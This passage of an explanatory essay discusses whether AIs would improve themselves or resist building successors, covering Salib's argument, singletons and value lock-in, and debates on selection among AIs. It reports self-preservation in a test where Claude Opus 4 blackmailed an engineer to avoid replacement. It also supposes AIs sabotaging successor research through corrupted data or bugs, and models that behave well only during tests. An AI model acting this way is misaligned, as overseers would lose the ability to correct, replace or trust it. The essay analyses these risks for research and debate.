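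Salib considers some ways around the problem. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy becomes a competitor. It could also run on faster hardware, which is safer but limited, and a large increase in speed might still change its values.

What an AI would do depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor (making sure the successor shares its goals).

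| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the risk comes first | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result |
| Self-improvement, then recognizing the risk | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Self-improvement, then alignment | Improves without pausing |
| Alignment comes first | Improves as soon as it can |

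Salib thinks AIs will probably recognize the risk of more capable successors before they can build or align them. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, but few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs could decide, progress would therefore level off at around human ability until they learned to control their successors.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. They expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an AI's choice depends on how likely its successor is to share its goals and how much more the successor could achieve.

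### Comparison with the replacement effect

Salib's argument resembles the replacement effect, which weakens a monopolist's incentive to innovate. Suppose an AI can achieve 60 units of what it values, and a successor could achieve 100. If the successor is certain to share its goals, the AI gains 40, as does a monopolist whose profits would rise from 60 to 100. Salib grants that an AI might then gladly accept replacement.

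The comparison fails when the AI isn't certain. A monopolist owns its new product and collects the profit, whereas an AI may get nothing from a successor with different goals. With a probability p that the goals match, building the successor is worthwhile only if

100p > 60

so p must exceed 60%. The monopolist in this example would always accept a free improvement, but the AI might refuse one.

The replacement effect is proportionally strongest for small improvements, whereas Salib's AI faces the most risk from large ones, because a much more capable successor would be harder to stop if its goals were wrong. More research money can overcome the replacement effect, but an AI in Salib's position would need better alignment methods to reduce that risk.

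Rivals weaken both kinds of reluctance. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will take everything unless the AI improves, standing still is worth only 30, so p needs to exceed only 30%. An AI with no rivals could wait without that risk. Salib's argument therefore gives the sceptic a better reason to expect a pause than the history of firms does, although the pause would end once the AI solved alignment.

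The evidence so far is mixed. Current models already do a large part of the work of producing their successors, and progress has not levelled off at human ability. But Salib was writing about AIs that decide for themselves, and developers still decide which models to train, so this doesn't refute Salib's argument. In a dominant line of models under one developer, the models' reluctance to help build their successors would matter only if they could refuse or sabotage the work. Salib suggests they might sabotage it by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code.

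Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes a test of how the model responds to being replaced. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails saying that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. It tried to blackmail that engineer more often when the replacement seemed not to share its values, as Salib would expect. But it also did so in 84% of runs when the emails described a more capable replacement with the same values, which Salib's argument doesn't explain. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the percentage is weak evidence about ordinary use.

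### Slower improvement, stagnation and collapse

A dominant AI could improve more slowly than competing AIs would, stop improving, or lose its abilities or control. These outcomes have different causes, but evidence for a slowdown is often taken as evidence for stagnation or collapse.

The main issue in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further an AI improves when it uses its gains to improve itself again. Suppose each improvement makes possible another k times as large. If k is 0.9, the improvements shrink and their total never exceeds ten times the first. If k is 1, they stay the same size, and if k is above 1, they grow.

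A lack of rivals might double the time each improvement takes without changing k, in which case progress would slow but never stop. The lack of rivals would cause stagnation only if it pushed k below 1. If k is below 1 because good ideas are running out, competing AIs would stagnate too.

The evidence about firms mostly concerns how fast an economy improves. Klenow and Li's estimates imply that American productivity growth might fall from 1.64% to about 1% a year without young firms. That would be a large loss over a century, but productivity would still rise 2.7-fold, compared with fivefold at the higher rate.

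A dominant AI that stagnates need not collapse. A stagnant company usually fails because a rival takes its customers, but a dominant AI by definition has no rival able to do that. It could stay in control for a very long time without improving. Only something else, such as a natural disaster or a conflict among its own parts, would bring it down. The Soviet economy, for example, slowed for decades before the state broke up in 1991, and the breakup also needed political causes, including nationalism in the republics and a failed coup.

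### How long a dominant system could last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It could be an AI or a world government, for example. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not.

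A singleton has to be without rivals only at the highest level, so it could allow companies, laboratories or AI systems to compete beneath it, as governments do now.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make such an order last for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and successors interpret the rules differently. A digital system could keep an exact record of its goals and repair any damage to it.

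Suppose a system stores ten copies of its goals, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in any year. Every year, the system replaces any damaged copies from a good one. If damage to each copy is independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Over a trillion years, the total risk is about 10⁻¹⁸.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that copies fail independently, because a war or a software flaw could damage every copy at once. Preserving the words of a goal also doesn't settle what they mean in an unforeseen situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the system could store the minds that first interpreted the goals and consult fresh copies of them.

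*What is lock-in* reports Riedel's definition, under which an AI singleton locks in its values if they never change. The essayist Holden Karnofsky relied on the possibility of lock-in when he argued that this century may be the most important in history. But he conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of the topic was not thorough and had no detailed technical report behind it. A later paper by Finnveden and colleagues partly fills that gap by arguing that lock-in is technically feasible, but it does not argue that lock-in is likely.

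Error correction preserves a system but doesn't keep it suited to a changing world, as old software shows. If Salib is right, the safest way for an AI to preserve its goals is to avoid changing itself until it knows how to align the changed version. It could then stagnate for a long time while its goals stayed stable. If it solved alignment, it could improve its abilities without changing its goals.

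### When competition favours harmful traits

Other writers worry more about too much competition between AIs than too little. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary, later models inherit features from earlier ones, and some do better than others because of their features. Hendrycks argued that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt the most effective agents, which he expected to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

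Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine*, an article in *Philosophical Studies* that Boudry (2025) summarized in a post of the same name. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is enough to make them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet most are friendly because breeders select against aggression. They argue that the more that intelligent agents direct selection, the less it resembles natural selection. In their view, AIs are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

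Boudry adds that fierce competition doesn't have to produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry attributes similar safety improvements in nuclear power partly to public fear of radiation.

The distinction between breeding and blind selection is good, but these examples only partly support it. A deceptive AI might look like a helpful one, so its failure could be harder to see than a plane crash. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only on "external and visible characters", and AI developers face the same limit. If they remove every model that behaves badly in tests, they may be left with honest models, or with models that behave well only during tests. The nuclear case is weak evidence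 that competition alone makes products safe, because much of the selection came from regulators responding to public fear.

Domestication also depends on people keeping control of which AIs reproduce. In February 2025, Boudry pointed out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself. AI now does much more of the research behind new models, although developers still choose which ones to release. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could become very dangerous if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce.

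A single dominant AI would end competition between developers, but its owner might make thousands of variants of it compete for computing power to avoid stagnation. This could favour variants that are good at obtaining computing power rather than at doing useful work. The result would depend on who chose the winners and whether they could see the traits they were selecting.
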